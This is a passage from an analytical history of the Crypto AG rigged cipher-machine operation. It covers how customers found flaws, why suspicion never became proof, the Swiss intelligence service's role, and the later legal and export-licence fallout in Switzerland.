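The CIA's historians boasted that at least two foreign countries, "and possibly as many as five or six", could read the customers' secrets. German papers name more. Besides the United States and Germany, they list Denmark, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden "among others", which makes at least eight. (Swiss intelligence also gained access in the 1990s.)

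Once this many services knew of the weakness, no single owner could easily stop the others from using it. The BND maintained that the CIA shut the Germans out after they left, but Dobson writes that the BND then turned to Swedish intelligence for help. Sweden was well placed to help because Widman had agreed to work for the CIA and BND only if he could share the technical secrets with the Swedes.

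The computing power needed to break a weakened cipher kept some eavesdroppers out, at least for a while. In the late 1970s Philips and TIVC weakened the commercial version of the Aroflex cipher machine so that breaking it meant trying about 16.8 million systems of equations. Ordinary computers of the time could not do that, so Philips designed a special chip. A device built with these chips ran a million steps a second and took 150 steps for each system, so it needed at most 42 minutes. The Dutch sold the device to the Americans and to their own Maximator partners. This kind of protection also weakens as computers get faster.

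Several customers found weaknesses without help from the owners. According to the Crypto Museum, Italy and Egypt had discovered the flaw in the H-460 by 1976. Austria and Yugoslavia found one in the MCC-314, a machine for enciphering large volumes of traffic. In November 1978, the Yugoslavs showed two visiting Crypto AG employees how they could break it.

A customer that made such a discovery could try to use it to read other countries' messages. The Argentine navy clearly hoped to do so when it found the flaw in the HC-500 series in 1979, but it is not known whether any customer succeeded. The West's opponents were also studying the machines, as shown by a Cuban analysis of the H-460 that reached East Germany in 1988, but no published evidence shows how much traffic they read.

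### Which allies could have secure machines

The CIA and BND agreed at first that Sweden, Switzerland and every NATO country could buy machines whose messages the two services could not read. The NSA gradually got six NATO members, including Türkiye and Belgium, removed from this list over the BND's objections. Wolbert Smidt, a former senior BND official, complained that the Americans wanted to treat allies "just like they dealt with the countries of the Third World".

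When Türkiye approached Crypto AG for new equipment, the Americans wanted to sell it a rigged machine, but the Germans did not. The Americans then turned to Philips for the weakened Aroflex, through the Dutch authority responsible for secure communications. Jacobs writes that this authority hid the project from the Dutch codebreakers at TIVC for several years, while their Maximator partners asked them about the unfamiliar messages coming out of Türkiye. According to the Crypto Museum, the Germans could no longer read Turkish diplomatic traffic after the change.

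Neutrality alone did not protect a country. Austria and Ireland, both neutral, are on the museum's list of targets. Sweden and Switzerland had secure machines because influential insiders demanded them, first Hagelin for both countries and later Widman for Sweden.

West Germany's defence of its allies also had limits. Belgium bought weakened Crypto AG machines, and the BND gave its Maximator partners the algorithms they needed to read Belgian messages, which the Americans and British could also read. Jacobs attributes this to Belgium's lack of codebreaking expertise, which kept it out of Maximator and therefore without the protection that members had.

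## Why suspicion did not become proof

Belgium lacked the codebreakers to discover that its Crypto AG machines were weak, but several other customers had skilled enough codebreakers. By the end of 1979, at least six governments had found a real weakness in a machine they had bought. They usually complained, received a repair and kept buying from Crypto AG. No published evidence shows that any of them learned who owned the company.

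Customers with good mathematicians can prove that a machine has a flaw by breaking their own messages. This does not prove that someone put the flaw there on purpose, because careless designers make the same mistakes. To prove intent, the customers would have to know who supplied the algorithm and why the company's management chose it over the alternatives. Even proof of rigging would not have revealed the owner, since Hagelin might have done it for money or the Swiss government might have ordered it. The evidence of ownership consisted of bearer shares and blank assignments held by a few trustees, which codebreaking could not have uncovered.

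### What the customers found

By 1976 Italy and Egypt were demanding an explanation for the weak algorithm in their H-460s. According to the Crypto Museum, the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, relied on his usual charm, and the company installed its replacement algorithm. Italy remained a customer and was Crypto AG's third-largest in 1981.

Egypt complained again in the autumn of 1978, this time about the T-450 teleprinter encryptor, and again accepted a repair, but it remained suspicious into the 1980s. Kjell-Ove Widman, the company's scientific adviser, who secretly knew about its intelligence role, asked the Egyptians what was wrong. They criticised features that had nothing to do with security, and he concluded that they were guessing. They were right to distrust the company, though for poor reasons, and they eventually switched to Mils Electronic.

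When the Syrian army noticed that the algorithm in its CSE-280 voice encryptors was weak, Peter Frutiger, Crypto AG's head of research, replaced it with a secure one. The NSA found out in late 1976. In a slightly different account in the Daily Herald, Miller writes that Syria's diplomatic traffic became unreadable. Frutiger made several trips to Damascus, so he may have repaired more than one product. Syria could not have known that this repair differed from those the company gave other customers. Syria was still using Crypto AG equipment in the late 1980s, when it appeared on the NSA's list of targets.

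In late November 1978 the Yugoslavs showed two visiting Crypto AG employees, neither of whom knew of the company's secret role, how to break the MCC-314. The following month two NSA specialists flew to Frankfurt with a repair, where they learned that the company's engineers had already sent the customer one of their own. Yugoslavia remained a customer. By demonstrating the attack to the supplier, the Yugoslavs gave up any chance of using it quietly against other countries, which suggests they thought they were reporting a defect and did not suspect a plot.

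The Crypto Museum also says that Frutiger repaired the MCC-314 in 1974, after Austria and Yugoslavia had found a weakness in it. This cannot be the 1978 repair, because he left the company in March 1977. Either the Yugoslavs broke the machine twice or one of the dates is wrong.

In June 1979, the Argentine navy summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires over the flaw in the HC-500 series. He feared for his life, because Argentina's military government was killing opponents by throwing them out of aircraft over the sea. He could offer a repair immediately because one of his engineers had found the same flaw in February. The CIA suspected that Frutiger, by then a disaffected former employee, had tipped off the navy, but never proved it.

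The Argentines accepted the repair. They hoped to exploit the flaw against their neighbours, and a government with that aim has a strong reason not to tell other customers what it has found. Complaints therefore reached the company separately. Only the company and its owners knew how many complaints there had been, so each customer could believe that it had found an isolated fault.

After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina had stronger grounds for suspicion than a mathematical weakness, because it had learned that its enemies had been reading its messages. This time Widman went to Buenos Aires. He conceded that the NSA had probably broken Argentina's two analogue voice scramblers, one made by Datotek and the other by Crypto AG. Analogue scramblers were notoriously insecure. But he insisted that the HC-500 machines were unbreakable. The CIA's historians, whom Miller quotes in the Daily Herald,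 wrote that the Argentines "swallowed hard, but kept buying CAG equipment".

The bluff was clever because it explained how the secrets had leaked and did the company little harm. The part about the scramblers was also true. The Argentines could have tested the explanation by checking whether the British had known anything that Argentina had sent only as text on an HC-500 machine. No published account records whether they tried.

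Widman often admitted to a smaller fault. He discussed weaknesses openly with customers, told them truthfully that the algorithm dated from before he joined the company, and promised to fix it. When Chile complained, he feared that its experts were very close to breaking the encryption on their own HC-500 machines, so he offered Chile a stronger algorithm made exclusively for it, which it accepted.

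Melina Dobson, Jason Dymydiuk and Sarah Mainwaring of the University of Warwick write in an article on the operation that the replacement machines usually calmed the customers. Their claim that these machines were no more secure is too strong, because the NSA's own repairs made the messages harder to break and Frutiger's repair for Syria shut the agency out.

### How much a flaw should change a buyer's mind

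These discoveries did not justify a confident accusation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a buyer thinks one cipher firm in ten rigs its machines, so that out of 1,000 firms, 100 are dishonest and 900 are honest. Suppose also that customers find a serious flaw in the products of 40 percent of the dishonest firms and 20 percent of the honest ones. They would then find flaws at 40 dishonest firms and 180 honest ones, so a firm with a flawed product would still probably be honest.

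Customers then find flaws at 40 rigged firms and 180 honest ones. Of the 220 firms with a known flaw, 40 are rigged, or about 18 percent. In general, Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true:

1/9 × 2 = 2/9

Odds of 2 to 9 mean 2 chances in 11, again about 18 percent. The flaw has nearly doubled the buyer's suspicion, but the firm is still probably honest.

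The firm then offers a prompt repair. An honest firm would do so to save its reputation, and a rigged one to save the operation. If all 220 firms offer a repair, 40 of them are still rigged, so the probability stays at 18 percent and the offer is not evidence of good faith.

A second flaw would raise the figure to about 31 percent only if it were independent of the first. The flaws at Crypto AG were not independent, because inexperienced engineers could have caused both. The CIA and the BND later required any weakness they put into a machine to pass for human error. If they had fully succeeded, such flaws would have been as common at honest firms as at rigged ones, and finding one would have left the buyer's estimate at 10 percent.

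The 10 percent starting figure is the most doubtful number in the example. Western intelligence services owned or controlled 16 of the 18 cipher makers on the Crypto Museum's list, though the list is too selective to give the right figure. A buyer who had started at 50 percent would have reached 67 percent after finding a single flaw. The customers' main mistake was probably trusting cipher makers too much before they found anything wrong.

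To accuse the firm with confidence, a buyer would have needed to see it do something that an honest firm hardly ever does. If a rigged firm were 50 times as likely to do it, seeing it would raise the probability that the firm was rigged from 18 percent to about 92 percent. Such evidence existed only inside the company.

### What the engineers saw

When Egypt complained about the T-450 in 1978, Crypto AG had two possible repairs. Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who knew nothing of the ownership, had changed the algorithm so that nobody could break it. Dave Frasier of the NSA had designed a change that made it stronger but still breakable. After a fierce internal dispute, the company sent the Egyptians Frasier's version. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for sending the weaker repair when the stronger one was ready, but the Egyptians never learned that there had been a choice.

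(The Crypto Museum dates Spörndli's repair to 1978 in one place and to 1967 in another. The earlier date must be wrong, since the T-450 went on sale in 1969.)

Spörndli also found the flaw for which Wagner had a repair ready for Argentina. The museum thinks he probably got the idea from a seminar by the American cryptographer Martin Hellman. Miller's article in the Daily Herald gives equal credit to Spörndli's colleague Mengia Caflisch, who tested the machines with him. Spörndli told Miller that the algorithms "always looked fishy."

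Caflisch had researched radio astronomy at the University of Maryland before she returned to Switzerland and applied for a job at Crypto AG in 1978. Wagner hired her at once. NSA officials warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She went on to break the HC-500 algorithm that the NSA had just repaired, and to design the secure algorithm that went into 50 HC-740 machines before management stopped it. She told Miller that "not all questions appeared to be welcome".

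Both engineers had better evidence of intent than any customer, because they had seen management replace good algorithms with worse ones. But they did not know who was behind it, and Wagner's hints led the research staff to suspect the German government. Both stayed for years, Spörndli for 16. He sometimes told himself that it might be better if "the good guys in the United States" knew what dictators were up to, which he now calls "a cheap self-excuse". Caflisch left in 1995, partly because of her doubts, and has wondered since the disclosures whether she should have left sooner.

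Frutiger tried to expose the company. Wagner dismissed him on 10 March 1977 because of the Syrian repair. The CIA was furious because it would rather have kept him on the payroll to keep him quiet. The NSA secretly tried to find him another job.

Accounts of what Frutiger knew conflict. Miller writes only that Frutiger had long suspected the company of working with German intelligence. The CIA history goes further, and Frutiger himself told NZZ am Sonntag in 2020 that he had cooperated with the Americans and had left the company by choice, for reasons of conscience. The Motorola minutes of August 1975 list him at a meeting with an NSA employee and a CIA employee. The Crypto Museum takes this as support for his claim to have cooperated, but the two Americans were posing as private consultants, so he may not have known whom they worked for.

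In 1977 a former head of research at Crypto AG went to the Swiss federal police through contacts in the army leadership from his military service. The Control Delegation does not name him, but he was almost certainly Frutiger. He told the police that German and American intelligence organisations owned the company and that it weakened its export machines on their orders. So he knew the essential facts by 1977, whether someone had told him or he had worked them out. His claim to have cooperated is harder to reconcile with his repair for Syria, unless he had changed his mind by then. The dismissal also seems better supported than the resignation, because the CIA's historians had no obvious reason to invent the agency's anger at Wagner.

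### The Swiss army examines a machine

The police passed Frutiger's allegations to the army's Federal Office for Signal Troops. In April 1979 its experts recommended obtaining a suspect machine abroad and analysing it. The federal prosecutor and the head of the federal police agreed that August, but it took a long time to find a suitable country willing to help. In March 1980 the police chief decided not to open a formal investigation for the time being.

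The office finally got access to a neighbouring country's machine in 1982. A year later it reported that it could not prove that anyone had altered the device, but could not completely rule it out either, because the circuit did not match the user documentation. According to the Control Delegation, the office then concentrated on the security of machines used in Switzerland and had no resources left for the police's question.

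These examiners had an advantage over every customer because a former head of research had told them what had happened and who was responsible. They still could not establish intent from the machine. The mismatch with the documentation could have been a sign of rigging, but someone could also have changed the design and forgotten to update the manual.

The police could have learned more from the company's internal records. Records of the Egyptian repair, for example, would have shown that management had turned down a stronger algorithm. But the police needed firmer grounds for suspicion before opening a formal investigation, and the best grounds were probably in files they could get only through such an investigation. The same problem came up again in 1994.

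### Hans Bühler's arrest and the police inquiry

Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, flew to Tehran on 14 March 1992 and was due back six days later. On 31 March the Swiss embassy told the company that Iran had arrested him, along with the owner of its local distributor, the owner's brother-in-law and an Iranian officer. The accusations were spying, bribery, illegal contacts and illegal use of alcohol. According to the Crypto Museum, the Iranians never mentioned rigged machines.

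Miller presents the arrest as Iran's delayed response to suspicions it had held since 1986, when President Reagan cited the intercepted Libyan messages in a speech. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines and questioned Bühler about it at the time. But the CIA later concluded that Iran had probably seized him to bargain for the release of Zeyal Sarhadi, an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested over the murder of the former prime minister Shapour Bakhtiar. The CIA's explanation fits the charges better. It also fits Iran's decision to resume buying from Crypto AG almost immediately. Iran could have had both motives.

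Bühler knew nothing about the owners, but after nine months in prison he suspected that Iran knew more about his employer than he did. He talked to journalists, and the company dismissed him on 10 March 1993, although the CIA and the BND would have preferred to keep him close. He then contacted Frutiger. On 23 March 1994, Bühler said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND, not Siemens, was behind Crypto AG. Frutiger appeared in the Swiss report with his identity concealed. Around the same time, the journalist Res Strehle published a book on the affair.

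The federal police opened a new inquiry that month. By November they had questioned Bühler and 20 other people, including current and former employees, board members and advisers. Only two could report any tampering with machines, while the others had just heard rumours. In May 1994 the head of the federal police, Urs von Daeniken, told the Control Delegation that there were signs of two levels of encryption quality. His officers had also traced Crypto AG's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital.

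Both leads pointed in the right direction. But a company can have an honest reason to sell a stronger and a weaker version of a product, and the police could not find out who was behind the foundation. Two members of the Siemens advisory board gave unsatisfactory answers. The Justice Ministry's top official pressed Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on Crypto AG's board, to help clear up the ownership, apparently without result. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the firm, but it told the police that it had no sign of this.

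In their final report of 3 May 1995, the police said they had been unable to identify the true owners. They had also not found enough evidence to justify a formal criminal investigation.

The timing also helped the company. The BND handed over its shares three months after Bühler had named the agency on television, so anyone who fully traced the company's German ties after that would have found a former owner rather than a current one.

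In July 1997, at Crypto AG's request, the police sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive inquiry. The Control Delegation does not say what the company did with it. The letter would have been useful to show to a nervous customer, who could easily have mistaken the failure to find the owners for a finding that nothing was wrong.

### The press reports and the company's denials

Michael Grupe, Wagner's successor as chief executive, went on Swiss television in 1994 to dispute accusations he knew were true. The CIA's historians thought his performance was "credible, and may have saved the program".

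On 10 December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published the strongest evidence yet, the Motorola minutes of 1975. The American visitors had given their real names, and a Crypto AG employee had written them down. The company could not dismiss a document as the memory of an unhappy employee. The minutes connected the NSA to the design of a Crypto AG machine, but they did not show who owned the company's shares.

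The company responded with a two-page statement, which a reader quoted on Schneier on Security. In it, the company called any connection with the NSA "pure invention" and complained that the allegations merely repeated tales "which date back 25 or more years". An old accusation is less likely to make news, though its age has no bearing on whether it is true.

Der Spiegel followed in 1996 with the testimony of a former employee it called Ernst Polzer. He said that Nora Mackebee of the NSA had visited the firm more than once and insisted on certain algorithms, and that the ZfCh had supplied the algorithms for the firm's voice encryption. The Crypto Museum believes Polzer was Frutiger. If so, the police complaint of 1977, the disguised television interview and the Spiegel article all came from the same man, and there was less independent confirmation than readers would have thought. That would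 also have made it easier for Grupe to blame the allegations on "disgruntled employees", since Frutiger did have a grievance, although his information was good.

Wayne Madsen's article of 1998, with its largely mistaken claim about transmitted keys, gave the company something it could truthfully deny.

The publicity led at least half a dozen countries to cancel or suspend their contracts, according to Miller's report in the Daily Herald. They included Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Argentina, Italy and Egypt had all found or complained of weak machines years earlier, so they had reason to take the accusations more seriously than a customer who had never seen a flaw, although nobody has published why they acted.

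### Why customers stayed

In a 2020 article, Dymydiuk asks how the operation lasted for decades when journalists and customers kept identifying the weak machines and the company's ties to intelligence. He attributes this to a combination of geopolitical influences on the target countries, customers' limited resources, and the individual brilliance of the CIA's and BND's agents inside Crypto AG. In his view, other operations of this kind would have failed.

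The explanation that customers lacked resources is well supported. Many governments, especially in poorer countries, never got round to replacing their machines, according to the documents Miller read. But a lack of resources better explains why customers failed to notice a weakness than why they stayed after finding one. Italy, Yugoslavia and Argentina all had people who could break the machines. A determined government could also build its own equipment. Crypto AG lost most of its Iraqi business because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production.

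Buyers had a limited choice of suppliers because Washington could deny export licences to rivals such as Datotek. When the Cold War ended, former Eastern bloc countries no longer wanted Soviet cipher machines, which gave Crypto AG a new market at about the time Bühler's arrest was damaging its reputation elsewhere.

Individual skill mattered in particular meetings, above all in Buenos Aires, but it seems less important than Dymydiuk's summary suggests. From 1978 to 1980 Crypto AG's head of research was a former Siemens engineer who knew the secret and could not cope with it. He failed to calm angry customers or suspicious colleagues, began to drink heavily and lost his job after a traffic accident. Wagner also made an enemy of Frutiger, who knew the secret, by dismissing him. The operation survived both episodes because its ownership was hidden behind several intermediaries and very few employees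 had been told.

The difficulty of changing suppliers explains some of the delay. A cipher machine is useful only if the office at the other end has a compatible one, so a foreign ministry that changes suppliers has to replace the machines in all its embassies or run two systems side by side. This could easily keep a customer loyal for a few years and would also favour buying new machines from the same maker, but it hardly explains a delay of several decades.

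Good alternatives existed, but they were scarce and hard to recognise. Libya bought from Gretag, whose machines were secure, and other Crypto AG customers threatened to do the same. In the earlier calculation, a buyer who has found a flaw puts the risk at 18 percent. If every other firm still looks like a 10 percent risk, switching reduces the risk by only 8 percentage points and requires paying for a whole new network, so staying could be reasonable. Egypt switched to another firm that Western intelligence reportedly controlled.

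Some buyers may have known that the Americans could read their messages and accepted it because they cared more about keeping secrets from their neighbours. Argentina's plans for the flaw it found in 1979 show how much neighbours could matter, but its anger after the Falklands War suggests that it had not knowingly accepted the risk. Iran is even less likely to have accepted it, at least before 1992. American agencies learned about Iran's links to terrorism and its attempts to target dissidents from its messages, which it would hardly have sent on machines it believed the Americans could read. Its decision to resume buying after the Bühler affair is harder to explain, and the published sources give no reason for it.

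Customers may also have reassured one another without meaning to. When Andreas Linde took over Crypto AG's international business in 2018, he knew of the old allegations but regarded them as "just rumors". He told Miller that the company's large contracts with foreign governments reassured him, because he assumed those governments had tested its products vigorously and would have left if they had found anything wrong. A government could have reasoned the same way about the other governments that bought from Crypto AG, but several of them had tested the machines, found them weak and remained customers.

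## What the Swiss state knew and what a host state owes

The Swiss government was better placed than any customer to find out who owned Crypto AG. The company operated in Switzerland under Swiss law, and the federal police could question its directors. Switzerland's reputation had also helped sell the machines. How much the country owed the buyers depends on what its officials knew and when they knew it.

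A supplier's secret owner can deceive the host state as well as the customers. A deceived host owes those customers little beyond looking into serious warnings. A host that knows the truth and does nothing lets its reputation support the deception, and one that takes part also benefits from it. Switzerland was in each of these positions at some point, and often in two at once, because a few officials hid what they knew from the rest.

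| Period | What Swiss officials knew | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1977 | Nothing, as far as the surviving files show | Deceived |
| 1977 to 1993 | The police had a detailed allegation but could not prove it | Deceived, but warned |
| From autumn 1993 | A few people in the foreign intelligence service knew about the owners and the weak machines | The service looked away and quietly profited; ministers and police remained deceived |
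| From about 2002 | The service received technical details with American consent | The service took part; ministers remained deceived |
| From August 2019 | The defence minister knew the outline | The government began to catch up |

The years from 1977 to 1993 are the hardest to classify. The Control Delegation concluded that the police had investigated properly with the information they had, and found no sign that politicians had obstructed them. But no file shows how the police reacted in 1983, when the army's experts told them that they could not rule out manipulation. In 1988, eleven years after Crypto AG's former head of research had denounced the company to the police, they learned that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were trying to obtain its machines through intermediaries. Someone at the company then became a useful source, giving the police customer lists and reports of suspicious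 enquiries. This stopped when the officer in charge left, and the police seem to have forgotten about it.

### How the inquiry got its evidence

The government first treated the affair as a historical matter. In January 2020 it appointed a former federal judge, Niklaus Oberholzer, to investigate, but the defence ministry did not give him the MINERVA history or tell him about the files in the former bunker. On 15 February he reported that the records did not prove that any minister had known. The next day, Sunday newspapers reported on the bunker files, which supposedly proved that a minister had known.

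The Delegation had opened its own inquiry two days before Oberholzer's note, and it soon took over his inquiry. By law, the government may not withhold information from the Delegation. It heard 32 people, twelve of whom had left federal service, including two former defence ministers and a former justice minister. The best evidence was in eight boxes that the intelligence service had found in the bunker on 11 December 2019, a month after it first heard that such files might exist. The service's director said there had been no urgency. When the Delegation asked for an inventory, the service could provide only some keywords that one employee had jotted down on his own initiative.

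Oberholzer's secret report was meant for both the Delegation and the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, but the Council never read it. The Delegation would show it only to the defence minister, and the Council declined to read it unless all its members could. The Council therefore responded to the inquiry without having seen the fullest account of what its own intelligence service had done.

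### What the intelligence service did with the secret

In autumn 1993 Switzerland's foreign intelligence agency, the Strategic Intelligence Service, learned that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG. It began collecting the weak machines' algorithms and lists of customers so that it could break the machines itself. Only the head of the service (Fred Schreier, then his successors) and one or two colleagues at a time knew about this. In March 1994 the service sent the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, a note about the Bühler affair that left out who owned the company. Villiger was worried enough to ask army specialists whether the army's own machines were safe.

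The service needed a steady supply of algorithms, because knowledge of old ones loses its value as a manufacturer changes its products. In *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG*, Koop notes that Switzerland did not belong to Maximator, the European alliance whose members exchanged such algorithms. After the service became a civilian office in 2001, it secured lasting access only because the Americans agreed. An army unit intercepted messages for the service to decrypt, first from short-wave radio and later also from satellites through a system called Onyx, which was fully working by 2006.

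The Delegation reports knowing of specific cases in which the Swiss authorities and army benefited greatly, but does not describe them. The Swiss could also trade their knowledge with other services.

In the Delegation's view, the Americans knew that letting the Swiss service in on the secret would help protect their operation. A host state that reads the same messages can't expose the operation without exposing itself, and the BND was in the same position when it withdrew at the end of 1993.

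The secret survived several changes of leadership. In 2010 Switzerland merged its foreign and domestic services into the Federal Intelligence Service, whose first director, Markus Seiler, heard that year about the weak machines and something of the American connection. In 2017 staff explained to him how his service could exploit them. He refused to accept a written note. His successor, Jean-Philippe Gaudin, received much the same information in spring 2019 and ordered a full assessment. A few weeks later the service learned that journalists were working on the story.

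Gaudin told the defence minister, Viola Amherd, about the matter on 19 August 2019. She learned only part of it, because the assessment, finished in September, did not reach her until February 2020. In November 2019 Gaudin was still telling the Delegation that the matter belonged to the Cold War.

According to the Delegation, the service told none of Amherd's predecessors. Villiger may have heard the truth from someone else. Several files show that Crypto AG's managers believed their board member Georg Stucky had told him. Villiger told the inquiry that he had probably spoken to Stucky about the company, but did not remember hearing who owned it. The Delegation could not determine whether he had been told.

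### Why the cooperation was lawful

The Delegation judged the period before about 2002 separately from what followed. No statute specifically governed the foreign intelligence service in 1993. The Military Act of 1995 gave it the job of gathering information about foreign countries that was relevant to Swiss security. The Delegation thought this covered research into the weak machines only if the aim was to read foreign messages. It did not cover gathering other information about the company or its staff, which the service sometimes did.

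The service also had no authority to mislead the police, as it did during their 1994 inquiry. It put its own access and its good relations with the Americans ahead of a possible prosecution, a choice the Delegation says belonged to politicians.

Once the Americans had agreed to share the technical details, the Swiss went from spying on the company to cooperating with a foreign service. The government had already approved regular contacts with that service, in terms broad enough to include joint operations. The heads of the Swiss service denied that this was cooperation. The Delegation rejected their view as legally wrong and noted that it had given them an excuse for not informing their superiors.

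Calling it cooperation gave the service a legal basis for what it had done, but it also made Switzerland jointly responsible for Crypto AG's activities, because the Swiss and the Americans had acted by mutual agreement. The Delegation attached few consequences to this responsibility, and none of its twelve recommendations concerns warning or compensating the customers.

### What Article 34 permits

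The Intelligence Service Act of 2015 now governs such cases. The Delegation reads Article 34 as allowing the Swiss service to commission foreign services and private parties to gather information in Switzerland and abroad. Another article lets it act jointly with foreign services. Together, the two articles allow it to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to spy on other countries.

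A foreign service that used a Swiss company in this way on its own could be committing a crime, because the Swiss Criminal Code prohibits espionage against foreign states from Swiss soil. If the Swiss service takes part, that offence no longer applies. This distinction makes little sense for a customer in Cairo or Jakarta, because its messages are just as exposed either way and Swiss participation removes any hope that the Swiss police will step in. The law protects Switzerland's control over espionage on its territory, so it helps customers only when Switzerland has not taken part.

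The Act does require the expected intelligence to be in reasonable proportion to the operational and political risks and to the intrusion on people's rights. But the Delegation adds that the law does not require Switzerland to treat all foreign states alike in intelligence matters, and that doing so would conflict with proportionality. Few customers who chose a neutral supplier are likely to have expected this.

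Neutrality law may not help them either. The Federal Council denied any breach of the Hague Convention of 1907. Article 9 requires a neutral state to apply its restrictions equally to both sides in a war, and the government argued that the case involved no state restrictions. That argument addresses only one article, and it is weaker for the years when a Swiss service was reading the customers' messages than for the years when Bern knew nothing. Sassòli, as discussed earlier, thought a breach of impartiality was possible where a customer was fighting the United States.

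The government added that the affair had not harmed Switzerland's credibility, since hardly any foreign state had reacted. The lack of reaction is weak evidence, because a government that has just learned that others read its telegrams for decades may prefer not to draw attention to it, and can buy elsewhere without protesting. The Delegation did expect diplomatic difficulties with friendly states, but over machines that Switzerland was withholding after the disclosures.

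The employees have a stronger claim on the host state. Crypto AG's salespeople lived under Swiss law and knew nothing about the owners. After autumn 1993 the Swiss intelligence service knew why a trip to a hostile capital might endanger them. The Delegation wants politicians to consider the effects on employees, the economy and foreign relations before any such operation begins.

### How Switzerland got sound machines

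Every check that the Delegation learned of confirmed that Crypto AG had supplied the Swiss authorities with sound machines. The Delegation attributes this partly to the company developing and building the machines in Switzerland, which let Swiss specialists examine them and even influence their design. The specialists found and corrected weaknesses in several types of device. The intelligence service's knowledge of the export models also helped, since anyone who knows how a rigged algorithm works knows what to look for. The Delegation considers the ability to test ciphers inseparable from the ability to break them.

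Inspection was not the only reason Switzerland had secure machines. The CIA and the BND had agreed from the start that it could have them, so Swiss experts may never have faced a serious attempt to deceive them. Omnisec's insecure devices reached federal agencies before officials noticed the problem.

An exchange in March 2020 also suggests that inspection is difficult. The economics ministry asked whether experts could check the successor firms' machines for manipulation before export. The government's cybersecurity delegate replied that they could, but that the checks would take a great deal of time and probably would not give reliable results. The checks would also be unrealistic without the army's cryptologists, who had the expertise to protect Switzerland itself, but the defence ministry refused to lend them to check machines for foreign buyers.

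The Delegation therefore concluded that the federal government should buy no encryption from foreign suppliers and that its Swiss suppliers should be demonstrably Swiss-owned, though any other country that followed the same advice would not buy encryption from Switzerland.

The Federal Council promised to follow the recommendation as far as possible, but it had little room to do so. Officials use iPhones, and Switzerland cannot inspect Apple. All the encryption products that the administration then used for "internal" and "confidential" information came from abroad. Only one Swiss-controlled firm still offered such products, and no purchasing contract could stop its owners from selling the firm to foreigners. The government also saw practically no advantage in a secret Swiss design over open-source software, because both have to be checked. But it thought that using Swiss suppliers was mostly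 realistic for especially sensitive users, such as the intelligence service and the embassies.

### Export licences and a criminal complaint

By the time the affair became public, Crypto AG had been split up. Andreas Linde's Crypto International had the foreign business, CyOne Security supplied the Swiss authorities, and TCG Legacy was another successor. In early December 2019 the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) gave TCG Legacy a general export licence, which allows a company to export without applying each time. Two weeks later an intelligence official warned the economics ministry about the coming press reports. It would look bad if the public learned of such a recent licence.

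On 20 December the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, had SECO suspend the general licences of both exporting firms and told it to give no reasons. The Delegation called this unlawful, because the law did not provide for a suspension and there were no grounds for revoking the licences. It found that officials had looked for a justification afterwards. The Federal Council disagreed, citing doubts about the firms' internal export controls. Parmelin signed its reply as president of the government for 2021.

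SECO filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown on 25 February 2020, although the federal prosecutors had advised against it. Police secured almost 400 machines and left most of them in Crypto International's storerooms. In June the government authorised a prosecution and put 15 individual export applications on hold until the case was over.

Swiss exporters need a licence for strong encryption and for equipment that can break encryption. In its complaint, SECO reasoned that a machine with a weak cipher must have a codebreaking function, which Crypto AG had failed to declare. The Delegation pointed out that the buyer of a weak machine can't use it to break encryption. He already knows what his own messages say, and it was the Americans and their partners who could decipher them. By SECO's reasoning, the same weakness would also have both exempted a machine from licensing and made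 it subject to licensing. Export controls restrict who can buy dangerous technology and were not designed to protect buyers from the seller.

The prosecutors dropped the case on 8 December 2020. According to the Federal Council, they assumed that Crypto AG had exported machines with built-in weaknesses, but found that the exports were part of a cooperation between Swiss and foreign intelligence that had a sufficient legal basis from 2002. Switzerland's own participation thus became a reason not to prosecute. SECO approved all the pending applications on 30 December and issued new general licences the next day.

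The successor firms had spent a year without export licences, while the owners who had ordered the rigging were not penalised in Switzerland. The Delegation thought the government had probably breached good faith towards the companies by delaying their applications indefinitely. It also found the government careless about its own interests. Two army communications projects worth 2.2 billion francs depended on secure encryption, yet when the government stopped the exports, the defence ministry could not say how a bankruptcy of Crypto International would affect the army.

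### Whether the rules have changed

The Delegation's most important recommendation for future cases was that the defence ministry must inform the government whenever an intelligence operation with a foreign partner involves a Swiss company. The Delegation also recommended that the government set criteria for when it will decide on such an operation itself, but did not recommend banning these operations.

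In May 2021 the Federal Council accepted this in part. It wanted criteria based on an operation's political importance, with a Swiss company's involvement as only one indication, and left them to a later revision of the Act or its ordinance. It rejected the suggestion that the defence ministry lacked the means to control the service. An ordinance already required the service to report every operation to the minister each year, and the Crypto AG operation had never appeared in those reports because the people running it wanted to keep it from politicians. This is a fair point, but it also counts against the government's own plan, because new reporting criteria would not have helped if the same few people had ignored them.

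It is unclear whether those criteria exist yet. The government is now also revising the Act in response to a ruling by the Federal Administrative Court. The court found that the service's interception of radio and cable traffic violates fundamental rights and gave the state five years to fix this, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025). The government promised a bill for autumn 2026. It will send the new interception rules to parliament in a supplementary package with other changes to the Act, according to Hediger's *Umsetzung des Urteils zur Funk- und Kabelaufklärung beschleunigt*. Rules on interception do not determine when a foreign service may use a Swiss company, so the Delegation's 2020 reading of Article 34 is still the best available guide.

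The public argument in 2026 has been about another kind of access. The government plans to widen the ordinance on the surveillance of post and telecommunications. Proton, a Geneva company known for encrypted e-mail, and similar firms use Swiss law as a selling point, and the comment in Bilanz's *Datenschutz* (2026) calls the likely damage to the industry irreparable. *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry* (Zhang, 2026) presents the reforms as a conflict between policing cybercrime and protecting such firms.

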